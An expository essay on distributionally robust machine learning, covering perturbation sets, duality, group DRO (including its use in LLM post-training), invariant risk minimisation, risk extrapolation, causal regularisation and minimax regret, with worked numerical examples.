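$$D_\phi(q, p) = \sum_i p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function that is zero at 1, so identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A common choice is $\phi(s) = s \ln s - s + 1$, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another is $(s-1)^2$. With either of these, the ball contains only reweightings of the reference. If the training data include no cow on a beach, neither does any distribution in the ball, whatever its radius. The total variation distance, which uses $\tfrac{1}{2}|s-1|$, is different in its unrestricted form. A ball of radius 0.05 then includes distributions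 in which 5 percent of the cases come from anywhere at all.

A Wasserstein ball can also contain new cases, as long as they are close to old ones. The designer chooses a cost for turning one case into another, and the distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning the first into the second. Moving a tenth of the photographs by 5 units has an average cost of 0.5, the same as moving half of them by 1 unit. The ball's usefulness depends on whether the cost function assigns low costs to likely changes. If it adds up differences between pixels, replacing grass with sand has a very high cost, even though a photographer can easily make that change by going to a beach.

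The last set allows a small change to every input. Someone who changes an image slightly in order to cause a wrong answer has made an adversarial example, and adversarial training prepares a system for such changes. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ its maximum size. In a Wasserstein ball, the opponent has a budget for the average change and may spend it all on a few photographs. Here each photograph has its own limit. In practice, the training program takes a training image, changes it in several small steps that each increase the loss, and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond the limit. It then trains the system on the changed image with the original label. This assumes that no change within the limit alters the right answer.

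Many small changes can add up to a large change in a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01, and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. An opponent who may change each pixel by 0.05 lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. The sum falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. This is a rare case in which the inner maximum has an exact solution; for a neural network, the search may miss the worst change.

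Designers can combine these sets. The algorithm in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) first moves every training point to where the loss, minus a penalty for the move, is largest. It then gives more weight to the groups with the highest resulting losses. The algorithm therefore accounts for changes within each group as well as changes in the groups' proportions.

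### Turning the inner maximum into a solvable problem

Each of these sets contains infinitely many distributions. The standard way to avoid searching through them all for the worst one is duality, which replaces the maximisation with a minimisation over far fewer unknowns, often just one.

Suppose the designer has rough probabilities $p_i$ for the environments but doesn't quite trust them, and wants protection against any reweighting that multiplies each probability by at most $1/a$. The set then contains every distribution $q$ with $q_i \leq p_i/a$. The worst distribution in the set puts as much weight as this cap allows on the environment with the highest risk, then on the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to one. The expected risk under that distribution is the average risk over the worst fraction $a$ of cases, known as the conditional value at risk.

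Take system P, with risks of 1, 2, 3 and 40 in environments with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and let $a = 0.1$. The probability of environment 4 can rise tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. That leaves a weight of 0.9, and environment 3 can take all of it, because its own cap is ten times 0.09. The worst-case average is

$$0.1 \times 40 + 0.9 \times 3 = 6.7$$

The dual reaches the same number without looking for the worst reweighting. Write $L_i$ for the risk in environment $i$ and pick any number $c$. Then for every reweighting $q$ in the set,

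$$\sum_i q_i L_i = c + \sum_i q_i (L_i - c) \;\leq\; c + \frac{1}{a}\sum_i p_i \max(L_i - c,\,0)$$

The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms can only increase the sum, and so can replacing each $q_i$ with its cap. The right-hand side no longer contains $q$, so every choice of $c$ gives an upper limit for all reweightings at once. For P, the limit is 18.7 with $c = 0$, 13 with $c = 10$ and 3 + 10 × 0.01 × 37 = 6.7 with $c = 3$. Since one of the reweightings actually has an average of 6.7, no limit can be lower. In general the lowest limit equals the worst case:

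$$\max_q \sum_i q_i L_i = \min_c \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - c,\,0)\big] \Big\}$$

With a million training examples instead of four environments, the left side has a million unknown weights, while the right side has only one unknown, $c$. A training program can adjust $c$ and the system's parameters together in a single minimisation.

The figures for the other three systems are 12.5 for Q, 7.4 for R and 7.8 for S, so P is best. All four systems had these same risks when the designer merged environments 3 and 4, because those two environments make up the worst tenth of cases for each system. Unlike the 95 percent quantile, this measure depends on how bad the rare failure is. If S had a risk of 60,000 in environment 4, its conditional value at risk would be about 6,002. However, the designer now needs probabilities, because the cap applies to a reference distribution.

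Other sets have duals of a similar kind. For a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius $r$, the worst-case average is the lowest value, over all positive numbers $\lambda$, of

$$\lambda r + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\lambda}\big]$$

The exponential gives high losses extra weight, and a larger radius increases this effect. For a Wasserstein ball, $\lambda$ is a penalty per unit of movement, and each data point moves to where the loss minus the penalty for the move is highest. Kuhn and colleagues note that sets defined by conditions on moments beyond the mean and the variance generally make the problem NP-hard. No known method solves all such problems quickly, so researchers have to use approximations.

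Duality also connects the worst case with attitudes to risk. Conditional value at risk, which began as a way to judge investments by their worst outcomes, is a coherent risk measure. Coherent risk measures are defined by a few axioms, one of which is that the risk of two investments combined is never higher than the sum of their separate risks. Under a mild technical condition, every such measure equals the worst-case average loss over some set of distributions. An investor who uses one therefore prepares for the worst distribution in a set, even if she has never specified that set.

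### The group DRO algorithm

For known groups, the inner maximum is easy to compute but awkward to train on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the rough idea as computing the loss of every group, training only on the group with the highest loss, and repeating. When Sagawa and colleagues tried an earlier method that picked the worst group at each step, training was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and changes the weights gradually:

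1. Give every group a starting weight, for example the same weight for all.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply the weight of that group by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the system's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Adjust the system's parameters to lower the loss on the example, with a step proportional to the new weight $q_g$.
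6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose there are two groups, cows on grass with a loss of 0.2 and cows on sand with a loss of 2, and the step size is 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that each round updates both groups, as in the batch version in *CTC-DRO* (2025), a speech recognition paper. Both weights start at 0.5. If the losses don't change, the sand group's weight is 0.545 after one round and 0.86 after ten. An example of a cow on sand then moves the parameters about six times as far as an equally informative example of a cow on grass. As the loss on sand falls, the sand group's weight grows more slowly, and it starts to shrink once the loss on grass is higher.

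Game theorists call this way of updating weights Hedge. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) describes the procedure as a game between two learners, one that uses Hedge to raise the loss and one that uses gradient descent to lower it. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, so that it has no misleading local minima, the worst-case loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches its lowest possible value. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them the evidence is experimental. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, the method added less than 5 percent to the computing time.

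If the loss is convex and the set is suitable, some fixed weighting leads to the robust solution, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the best system has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average leads to a system with a worst-case loss of 1.

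Another difficulty is that the algorithm uses only training losses. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, leaving no group with a high loss to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method worked much better when they stopped training early or penalised large parameters.

### Two uses in training language models

Developers usually train a language model on huge amounts of text first and then on smaller collections for particular skills, such as mathematics or following instructions. Group DRO suits this second stage, called post-training, because the collections already divide the data into groups. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the worst group keeps changing. In the paper's experiments, it changed on average 20 to 41 times per thousand training steps, depending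 on the type of training.

This is a problem for any method that adds up past losses. If the losses in the example with the two groups of cows swapped after ten rounds, the algorithm would need another ten rounds to return to equal weights, and until then it would favor the group that is no longer the worst. Zang and colleagues instead estimate each group's loss from an average that gives recent batches more weight. They add a bonus that grows the longer a group goes unused, since its estimate becomes less reliable. At each step, the program trains on the group with the highest sum of estimate and bonus. "Regret" in their title means the gap between the worst-case loss during training and the lowest achievable worst-case loss, which is different from comparing a system with the best one for each environment.

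They compared this method with uniform sampling in six settings. Fine-tuning means training a model to imitate example answers, preference training means teaching it which of two answers people like better, and reinforcement learning means rewarding it for correct answers. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training and model | Worst group, uniform | Worst group, adaptive | Average, uniform | Average, adaptive |
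|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.15 | 28.52 | 39.36 | 37.89 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B | 22.07 | 24.22 | 25.98 | 25.29 |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.76 | 79.33 | 80.53 | 81.59 |
| Preferences, Llama3.2-3B | 73.79 | 77.42 | 81.06 | 81.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.89 | 21.81 | 28.98 | 28.74 |
| Reinforcement learning on common-sense questions, GLM4-9B | 77.91 | 84.88 | 84.08 | 87.74 |

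The worst group improved in all six settings, by between 1.4 and 7 percentage points. The average fell in three settings and rose in the other three, so protecting the worst group doesn't always hurt the rest. Over three runs with the Qwen2.5-3B model, the worst group gained 2.57 points, give or take 1.04, so the smallest gains could partly be luck. Another method did slightly better in that setting, with 80.25 percent, but it requires training an extra model for each group first. The adaptive method took 21.94 seconds per step, compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling. The experiments used only a few groups and models with at most 9 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well this would work for the much larger models that companies deploy.

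Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, don't rely on ready-made groups. They sort about 14,000 mathematics problems by how often the model being trained currently solves them, and move a problem to another group when its success rate changes enough. The training program then multiplies the effect of each problem by an exponential function of its group's recent average loss. This amounts to minimising a softened maximum,

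$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b}$$

where $L_b$ is the loss of group $b$. It exceeds the largest group loss by at most $\ln(B)/\eta$, or about 0.14 for four groups and $\eta = 10$. The softening keeps the program from chasing a single group whose loss looks high only by chance.

They tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7 to 55.7 percent for the smallest model, from 56.3 to 63.7 percent for the middle one and from 62.0 to 67.6 percent for the largest. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they are probably somewhat too high. In a smaller test on a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9 to 39.6 percent. Regrouping makes the method depend less on the designer's foresight, but all the groups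 still consist of problems from the same training collection.

### How large should the set be?

Enlarging the set cannot lower the worst-case risk, and it can change which system is best. Under the capped reweighting described earlier, P has the lowest worst-case average of the four systems when the probability of environment 4 can rise at most 33-fold. R is best from there up to about 67-fold, and Q is best beyond that. A designer who picks Q is therefore preparing for environment 4, which now comes up in one case in a hundred, to make up more than two thirds of cases. Sagawa and colleagues raise the same objection to divergence balls in general, that a large ball leads to systems that do well under implausible distributions and worse under plausible ones. They therefore prefer a few named groups, which allow large shifts but only in directions the designer has considered.

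Defenders of DRO reply that the designer can use statistics to set the size instead of guessing it. Delage and Ye showed how to choose the limits of their set from a sample so that the true distribution lies inside with any desired confidence. A divergence ball based on the likelihood of the data contains exactly the distributions that a standard test of fit would not reject.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 recorded cases came from environment 4. At 95 percent confidence, such a set includes frequencies of up to about 1.75 percent for that environment. If the relative frequencies of the other three environments stay the same, the worst-case average of P rises only from 1.87 to about 2.16. P remains the best choice, ahead of S at about 3.0 and Q at 10.4. The degree of caution now matches the designer's uncertainty about the frequencies. With more data, the radius can shrink towards zero, and the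 worst-case average then approaches the ordinary average.

This works well for uncertainty that comes from a limited sample. But like the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, it covers only the distribution that produced the data. A million photographs from pastures would justify a very small set around the pasture distribution, and any distribution of beach photographs would lie outside it. To allow for a distribution shift, the designer has to rely on knowledge of the application, or on how much several training environments differ.

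## Inferring the set from several training environments

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine two collections of animal photographs from different countries. Green pastures appear in 80 percent of the cow pictures in one collection and 90 percent in the other. This small difference shows that the link between cows and grass can vary. Designers usually lose this information by shuffling all their examples together before training.

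Any choice of perturbation set encodes assumptions about the test environments. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues choose the set by extending the differences among the training environments further in the same directions.

### Extrapolating the risks

If the two collections serve as the groups, group DRO covers every mixture of them, and in each mixture between 80 and 90 percent of the cows stand on grass. Minimax risk extrapolation goes beyond this range by allowing negative weights, as long as the weights add up to one. With a weight of 2 on the first collection and −1 on the second, the share of cows on grass is 2 × 80 − 90 = 70 percent, assuming cows are equally common in both.

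Since a risk is an average over a distribution, a weighted combination of the training distributions has the same weighted combination of their risks. Suppose a system has a risk of 1 in one training environment and 2 in another, and the weights must sum to 1, with none lower than −1. The worst case puts a weight of 2 on the higher risk and −1 on the lower one, which gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Under Group DRO, which allows only mixtures, the worst case is 2.

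For $m$ training environments and a minimum weight of $\lambda_{\min}$, the criterion is

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1\\ \lambda_e \geq \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)$$

The right-hand side follows because every environment must have a weight of at least $\lambda_{\min}$. This leaves $1 - m\lambda_{\min}$ to distribute, and putting all of it on the environment with the highest risk gives the maximum. In the example, the result is again 3 × 2 − (1 + 2) = 3. A minimum weight of zero reduces the formula to group DRO, and a more negative one extends the set further.

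Some of the extrapolated environments cannot exist. If a fence appears in 10 percent of the pictures in one collection and 30 percent in the other, weights of 2 and −1 produce an environment where it appears in −10 percent of the pictures. Preparing for impossible environments can make a system more cautious than necessary, as can using an overly large divergence ball.

### Why some training risks have to rise

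Arjovsky and colleagues devised a test of such methods with handwritten digits. The system has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and every digit is either red or green. A green digit belongs to the higher class with a probability of 80 percent in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and only 10 percent in the test environment. For red digits the proportions are reversed. Some of the labels are wrong on purpose, so even the best rule based on shape is right only 75 percent of the time. The shares of wrong answers are therefore:

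| Rule | Training env. 1 | Training env. 2 | Test env. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Go by shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Colour predicts the label better than shape in both training environments. Minimising the average risk therefore selects the colour rule, and so does group DRO, because the colour rule's worst training risk is 0.20 and the shape rule's is 0.25. Extrapolation can favour the shape rule instead. With two environments, the extrapolated worst case equals the higher risk plus the gap between the risks times the size of the negative weight. For the colour rule, this reaches 0.25 at a minimum weight of −0.5, so a more negative minimum weight favours the shape rule. At −7, the set is large enough to include the test environment, where the colour rule's risk is 8 × 0.20 − 7 × 0.10 = 0.90.

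Krueger and colleagues found that a simpler version was more stable and worked better. It adds up the training risks and penalises their variance:

$$\beta \,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta), \ldots, R_m(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)$$

The colour rule's risks add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule's risks add up to 0.50 and have a variance of zero. The shape rule therefore has the lower total once $\beta$ exceeds 80.

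Switching from colour to shape raises the system's risk in *both* training environments. A designer who only looks for lower training risks will therefore never make the switch, even though the shape rule's risk stays the same when the colours change.

The penalty can also do harm, because risks may differ for reasons unrelated to misleading features. Suppose one camera takes clear pictures and another takes blurred ones, so the lowest achievable risks are 0.1 and 0.3. The system can equalise its risks only by doing worse on the clear pictures. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their method did poorly in simulations where some environments were noisier than others.

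### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues' own method avoids this problem by comparing the best use of a feature in each environment instead of the risks. It splits the system into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns these features into an answer. The classifier has to be the best possible one for those features in every training environment at once:

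$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R_e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

A representation that keeps only colour fails this condition. The best estimate of the probability that a green digit belongs to the higher class is 80 percent in one environment and 90 percent in the other, so no single classifier is best in both. A representation that keeps only shape meets the condition because the best estimates are the same in both environments. This works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. If it counted only right and wrong answers, predicting the higher class for green digits would be the best use of colour in both environments, and colour would meet the condition too.

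A representation that discards all information about the input also passes, because the best constant prediction can be the same in every environment. Minimizing the sum of the risks is meant to exclude such useless solutions.

Solving this problem exactly is very hard, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. In practice, the training program fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1 and checks whether a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the risk in any environment. It minimises

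$$\sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \,|\, w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A system that goes by colour and is always 85 percent confident is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. A change of multiplier would help in both, in opposite directions, so the penalty is positive.

### The argument from causes

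The usual reason to expect a relationship that holds in two environments to hold in a third is that it is causal. Suppose that rain raises a river and a gauge measures the river's height. The river is added here to illustrate equations from an example by Arjovsky and colleagues. Rain $X_1$ varies around zero with a variance of $\sigma^2$, the height $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise with the same variance, and the gauge reading $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise with a variance of 1. $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

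Predicting the height from rain alone has an expected squared error of 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. If the predictor can also use the gauge, minimising the average error gives a weight of 1/16 to rain and 15/16 to the gauge, and the errors fall to about 0.92 and 0.96. If the gauge then jams and shows 1,000,000, this predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the rain-only predictor is as accurate as before.

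More generally, suppose the process that produces the label from its direct causes stays fixed, while interventions can change everything else. The relationship between the causes and the label is then the same in every environment. If the noise in the label also stays the same, a predictor that uses only the causes has the same risk in all of them. Any other predictor does worse under some intervention, so the causal predictor has the best worst case over a set that includes interventions of any size.

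Group DRO over the two training environments would not find the causal predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, a solution to the group DRO problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, a point where small changes have no first-order effect on that average. In the river example, every such average leads to a large coefficient on the gauge. The variance penalty also fails, because the causal predictor's risks of 10 and 20 are much further apart than 0.92 and 0.96. Invariant risk minimisation can succeed because the best coefficient for rain alone is 1 in both environments, while the best coefficient for the gauge differs between them.

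When the noise is equal, however, equal risks can be enough to identify the causes. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear systems in which the designer observes all the direct causes and every input has been set to three different fixed values, each in its own environment. Because the error is squared, a wrong coefficient makes the risk a quadratic function of the input's fixed value. A quadratic function that isn't constant takes any given value at most twice, so equal risks at three values rule out a wrong coefficient. A system with 20 inputs would need 60 such environments.

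### Results with coloured digits

Krueger and colleagues compared the methods on the coloured digits, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Minimax risk extrapolation | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Variance penalty | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Training on digits without colour | 73.5 | 73.0 |

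The three methods that look for a stable relationship lost about 16 points of accuracy in training but gained more than 40 points in the test. There they scored 4 to 7 points below a system that was never given the colours.

This success depended on information that the designer isn't supposed to have. Krueger and colleagues note that the comparison includes results from tuning on the test set, which came from the environment the methods were meant to handle unseen. In a benchmark suite where the designer may use only the training environments to choose the settings, including how strongly to apply each new objective, the new methods did about as well as empirical risk minimisation. Accuracy on coloured digits was 52.0 percent for empirical risk minimisation, 51.8 for invariant risk minimisation and 52.1 for the variance penalty.

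Krueger and colleagues also made some digits or shades rarer in one training environment than in the other, which adds a covariate shift. The variance penalty beat invariant risk minimisation in all three versions of this test. To check whether poor settings explained the difference, they tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. At strong imbalances, invariant risk minimisation never did better than chance, while the variance penalty did so in only 2 to 24 percent of trials, depending on the version. Good settings were therefore hard to find for the variance penalty too.

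### When there are too few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that a linear invariant predictor stays invariant in all environments if the training environments are diverse enough. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes this as their main generalisation result. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study how many training environments are needed. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, and $d_e$ others have a relationship with it that varies between environments. The learner gets unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, so any failure is due to the objective and not to a small sample.

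If the features combine linearly and $E > d_e$, invariant risk minimisation finds the best predictor that uses only the stable features. If instead $E \leq d_e$, its solution relies on the unstable features, and there is even a predictor that uses *only* unstable features and has a lower training risk than the best stable one.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two background features, the amount of grass and the amount of fence, vary with a variance of 1 around these averages for cows, and around the opposite values for other animals:

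| | Grass | Fence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training env. 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training env. 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Test env. | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has the same relationship with the label in both training environments, so it passes the test for invariance. If horns have an average of 1 and the same variance, predicting the label from horns is wrong about 16 percent of the time. Predicting it from the sum is wrong less than 2 percent of the time in training but more than 98 percent of the time in the test environment. A third training environment where the features have averages of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, because its average there would be 2.

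The coloured digits are an easy case in this respect because they have two training environments and one misleading feature. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the unstable features in photographs to far outnumber the environments.

If the features combine non-linearly, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the best stable one on the training environments and nearly minimises the penalised objective. In a sufficiently different environment, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained predictor on almost all inputs. If the unstable relationships are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is possible because the penalty constrains behaviour only on inputs that are likely in training, and a flexible system can behave differently elsewhere. The same argument applies to the variance penalty and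 similar methods.

This theorem proves that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Still, the method loses the guarantee that was the reason for choosing it, unless the training environments roughly cover the possible test environments. In that case, ordinary training may do just as well.

### The best achievable worst case

Rosenfeld and colleagues' results leave open what a designer should do with too few environments. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) ask how low a worst-case risk any method could reach in this situation. Several models of the world may fit the training data equally well but imply different worst-case risks for the same system. The worst-case risk is then only partially identified, meaning the data narrow it to a range. Kostin and colleagues propose preparing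 for the worst shift under the worst model that fits the data.

They work this out for linear systems in which an environment shifts the inputs and hidden confounders may be present. A hidden confounder is an unobserved factor that influences both the inputs and the label. When there is one, the correlation between an input and the label doesn't show how the label will respond when something shifts the input. The training environments show this only for the directions in which they shift the inputs.

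Take an input that never shifted in training. Suppose the designer knows only that raising it by 1 changes the label by somewhere between −2 and 2, and the predictor gives it a weight of $b$. If the input shifts by 3 in the test environment, the expected squared error can rise by up to

$$3^2 \times (2 + |b|)^2$$

This is 81 for a weight of 1 and 36 for a weight of 0. For large shifts, it is therefore best to ignore the input, even if it was useful in training. For small shifts, the input's usefulness can outweigh the danger, and the best weight lies between 0 and the weight that ordinary training would produce.

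Even the best policy leaves an increase of 36, and a shift of 6 would make it 144. In general, the lowest achievable worst-case risk grows without limit, in proportion to the square of the shift's size in new directions. In directions that did vary in training, this risk levels off, because the correct weight can be learned from the data and a predictor that uses it makes no additional error however large the shift is. More data from the same environments would not change either result.

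In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from three others. The training data combined untreated cells with cells in which an intervention had suppressed one of the three. When the test cells had undergone the same intervention, earlier methods that protect against exaggerated versions of the training shifts did best. When some of the test cells had an intervention on a different gene, those methods did worse than ordinary least squares. The predictor designed for partial identification then did better than both the earlier methods and least squares, and its lead grew with the share of test cells that had new interventions. This result on real cells is encouraging because the theory covers only linear systems.

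### Shifts of bounded strength

The causal predictor protects against interventions of any size, which may be far more protection than the designer needs. In the first river environment, a forecast from rain alone is better only if the gauge is off by a constant of more than about 3.2. Bellot and van der Schaar (2022) argue more generally in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* that causal predictors are typically not the best choice under moderate interventions, especially with hidden confounders.

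Hidden confounders also invalidate the conditions that the earlier methods rely on. In a simulation by Bellot and van der Schaar with true coefficients of 0 and 1, invariant risk minimisation estimated 0.75 and −0.76, and risk extrapolation estimated 0.14 and 0.62. They propose instead that the average product of each input and the remaining error should be equal across environments, though not necessarily zero. Using this condition, they estimated 0.01 and 0.95.

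*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, by Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), combines this condition with a limit on the strength of the shift. The method needs two training environments and a linear predictor, but the world itself need not be linear or even have a stable causal structure. Suppose an input $X$ has a true effect of 0.5 on the label $Y$, and a hidden confounder adds 0.5 to the average of $XY$ in both environments:

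| | Average of $X^2$ | Average of $XY$ | Best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Env. 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Env. 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives 0.75. Dividing the differences instead gives the true effect, because the confounder contributes equally in both environments, so it cancels out.

The perturbation set contains every distribution whose averages of this sort stay within a limit. The limit is the mean of the two training environments plus $\gamma/2$ times the size of the difference between them, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the shifts. For a coefficient $\beta$ in this example, the worst-case risk over the set is exactly

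$$\frac{R_1(\beta) + R_2(\beta)}{2} + \gamma\,(\beta - 0.5)^2$$

The best coefficient is 0.75 at $\gamma = 0$ and 0.625 at $\gamma = 2$, and it approaches 0.5 as $\gamma$ grows. By choosing $\gamma$, the designer can therefore set any compromise between the best average and the causal solution without searching for the worst distribution.

The limit is causal only if the average label given its direct causes follows the same linear rule everywhere and the confounding is actually equal across environments. Otherwise, a predictor can be robust over this set without being causal. Berarducci and colleagues also simulate a case in which the second environment shifts the label directly. The true effects of the two inputs are 1 and 0, but the limit is 0.44 and −0.92, because the second input is a consequence of the label and helps to predict the shift.

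On data from human retinal cells, whether the regularised predictor did better than ordinary least squares depended on the amount of training data. The training environments were 11,485 cells without a targeted intervention and 1,120 cells with interventions on some of the input genes, and the test covered 417 other interventions. With all the training data, ordinary least squares had the lower error in about 75 percent of the test environments, mostly by a small margin. With 100 cells from each training environment, it had the lower error in only 23 percent, and the regularised predictor avoided some of the largest errors.

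Cross-validation with all the training data had set $\gamma$ to 1.93. Berarducci and colleagues' approximate classification put 198 of the 417 test environments inside the corresponding set. The worst-case formula puts no limit on the risk in the other 219.

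## Minimising the worst regret instead of the worst loss

Kostin and colleagues showed that for shifts in new directions, even the lowest achievable worst-case risk grows without limit. A designer who cannot keep the loss low can still try to keep the avoidable part of it low. That part is the regret, and the minimax regret criterion picks the system whose largest regret over the set is smallest:

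$$\min_\theta \max_{e \in \mathcal{F}} \Big[ R_e(\theta) - \min_{\theta'} R_e(\theta') \Big]$$

Leonard Savage introduced this criterion in 1951 because Wald's worst-case rule seemed too conservative, according to *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026).

Suppose the newsagent buys papers for 1 each, sells them for 5, and knows only that demand lies between 0 and 200. Under Wald's rule she orders nothing, but on a day with 200 customers she would then miss a profit of 800. If she orders 160 papers, her regret never exceeds 160. With no customers she loses 160 on unsold papers, and with 200 customers she misses 40 sales at a profit of 4 each. Any other order has a regret above 160 at one of these two extremes.

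She still has to choose the set, because the same reasoning would lead her to order 800 if demand could reach 1,000. The regret also depends on which alternatives are available. Among the four systems in the first example, R had the smallest maximum regret, 3, while P had 5. Without Q, the lowest risk in environment 4 would be 38 instead of 35, and P and R would tie at 2. The choice between P and R therefore depends on Q, which is a little odd because the designer is not going to use Q.

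### Predicting almost as well as the best expert

A result about combining expert advice supports the forum remark that low worst-case regret is a sensible goal even when good predictions are impossible.

Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, imagine a forecaster who hears several experts' predictions each morning and then states her own probability of rain. Her loss is the distance between that number and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. If she says 0.7 and it stays dry, she loses 0.7. The weather can follow any pattern, including the worst one for her. If it stays dry whenever she says 0.5 or more and rains whenever she says less, she loses at least 5,000 over 10,000 days. No method has a better worst case than guessing at random, so Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues call a naive worst-case analysis fruitless.

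Regret compares a forecaster's total loss with that of the best single expert, chosen in hindsight. Most sequences of weather look random to both her and the experts, so nobody predicts much better than the others. The difficult sequences have a pattern that one expert has found, and she has to notice quickly that this expert is doing well.

One way to do so is Hedge, which uses the update rule from group DRO with the sign reversed, so that high losses lower a weight. Each of the $N$ experts starts with a weight of 1, and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' forecasts. After each outcome, she multiplies every expert's weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is that expert's loss that day and $\eta$ is the step size.

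The forecaster's loss on each day equals the weighted average of the experts' losses. She can therefore only lose much on a day when heavily weighted experts lose much, and then the total weight shrinks. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, the total weight after $T$ days is at most $N e^{-\eta L + \eta^2 T/8}$, where $L$ is her total loss. The best expert, with a total loss of $L^*$, still has a weight of $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total cannot be smaller than this one part of it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

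$$L - L^* \leq \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The best choice of $\eta$ turns the right-hand side into $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. For 100 experts and 10,000 days this is about 152, or 0.015 a day, whatever the weather does. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove a bound of about 155 for a related algorithm, the difference being a small extra term. They also show that no algorithm can improve on the constant in front of the square root when the numbers of experts and days are both large. Part of the reason is that, among many experts, some will do well by luck. If the weather and all the experts' predictions were coin tosses, the forecaster would expect to lose 5,000, while the luckiest of the 100 experts would typically lose about 125 less.

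The bound grows slowly with the number of experts. A million experts would raise it only to 263. With 100 experts and a million days, the bound is about 1,517, but the bound on regret per day falls to 0.0015. The bound also holds under any distribution shift, even one that an opponent has designed, because the argument makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from.
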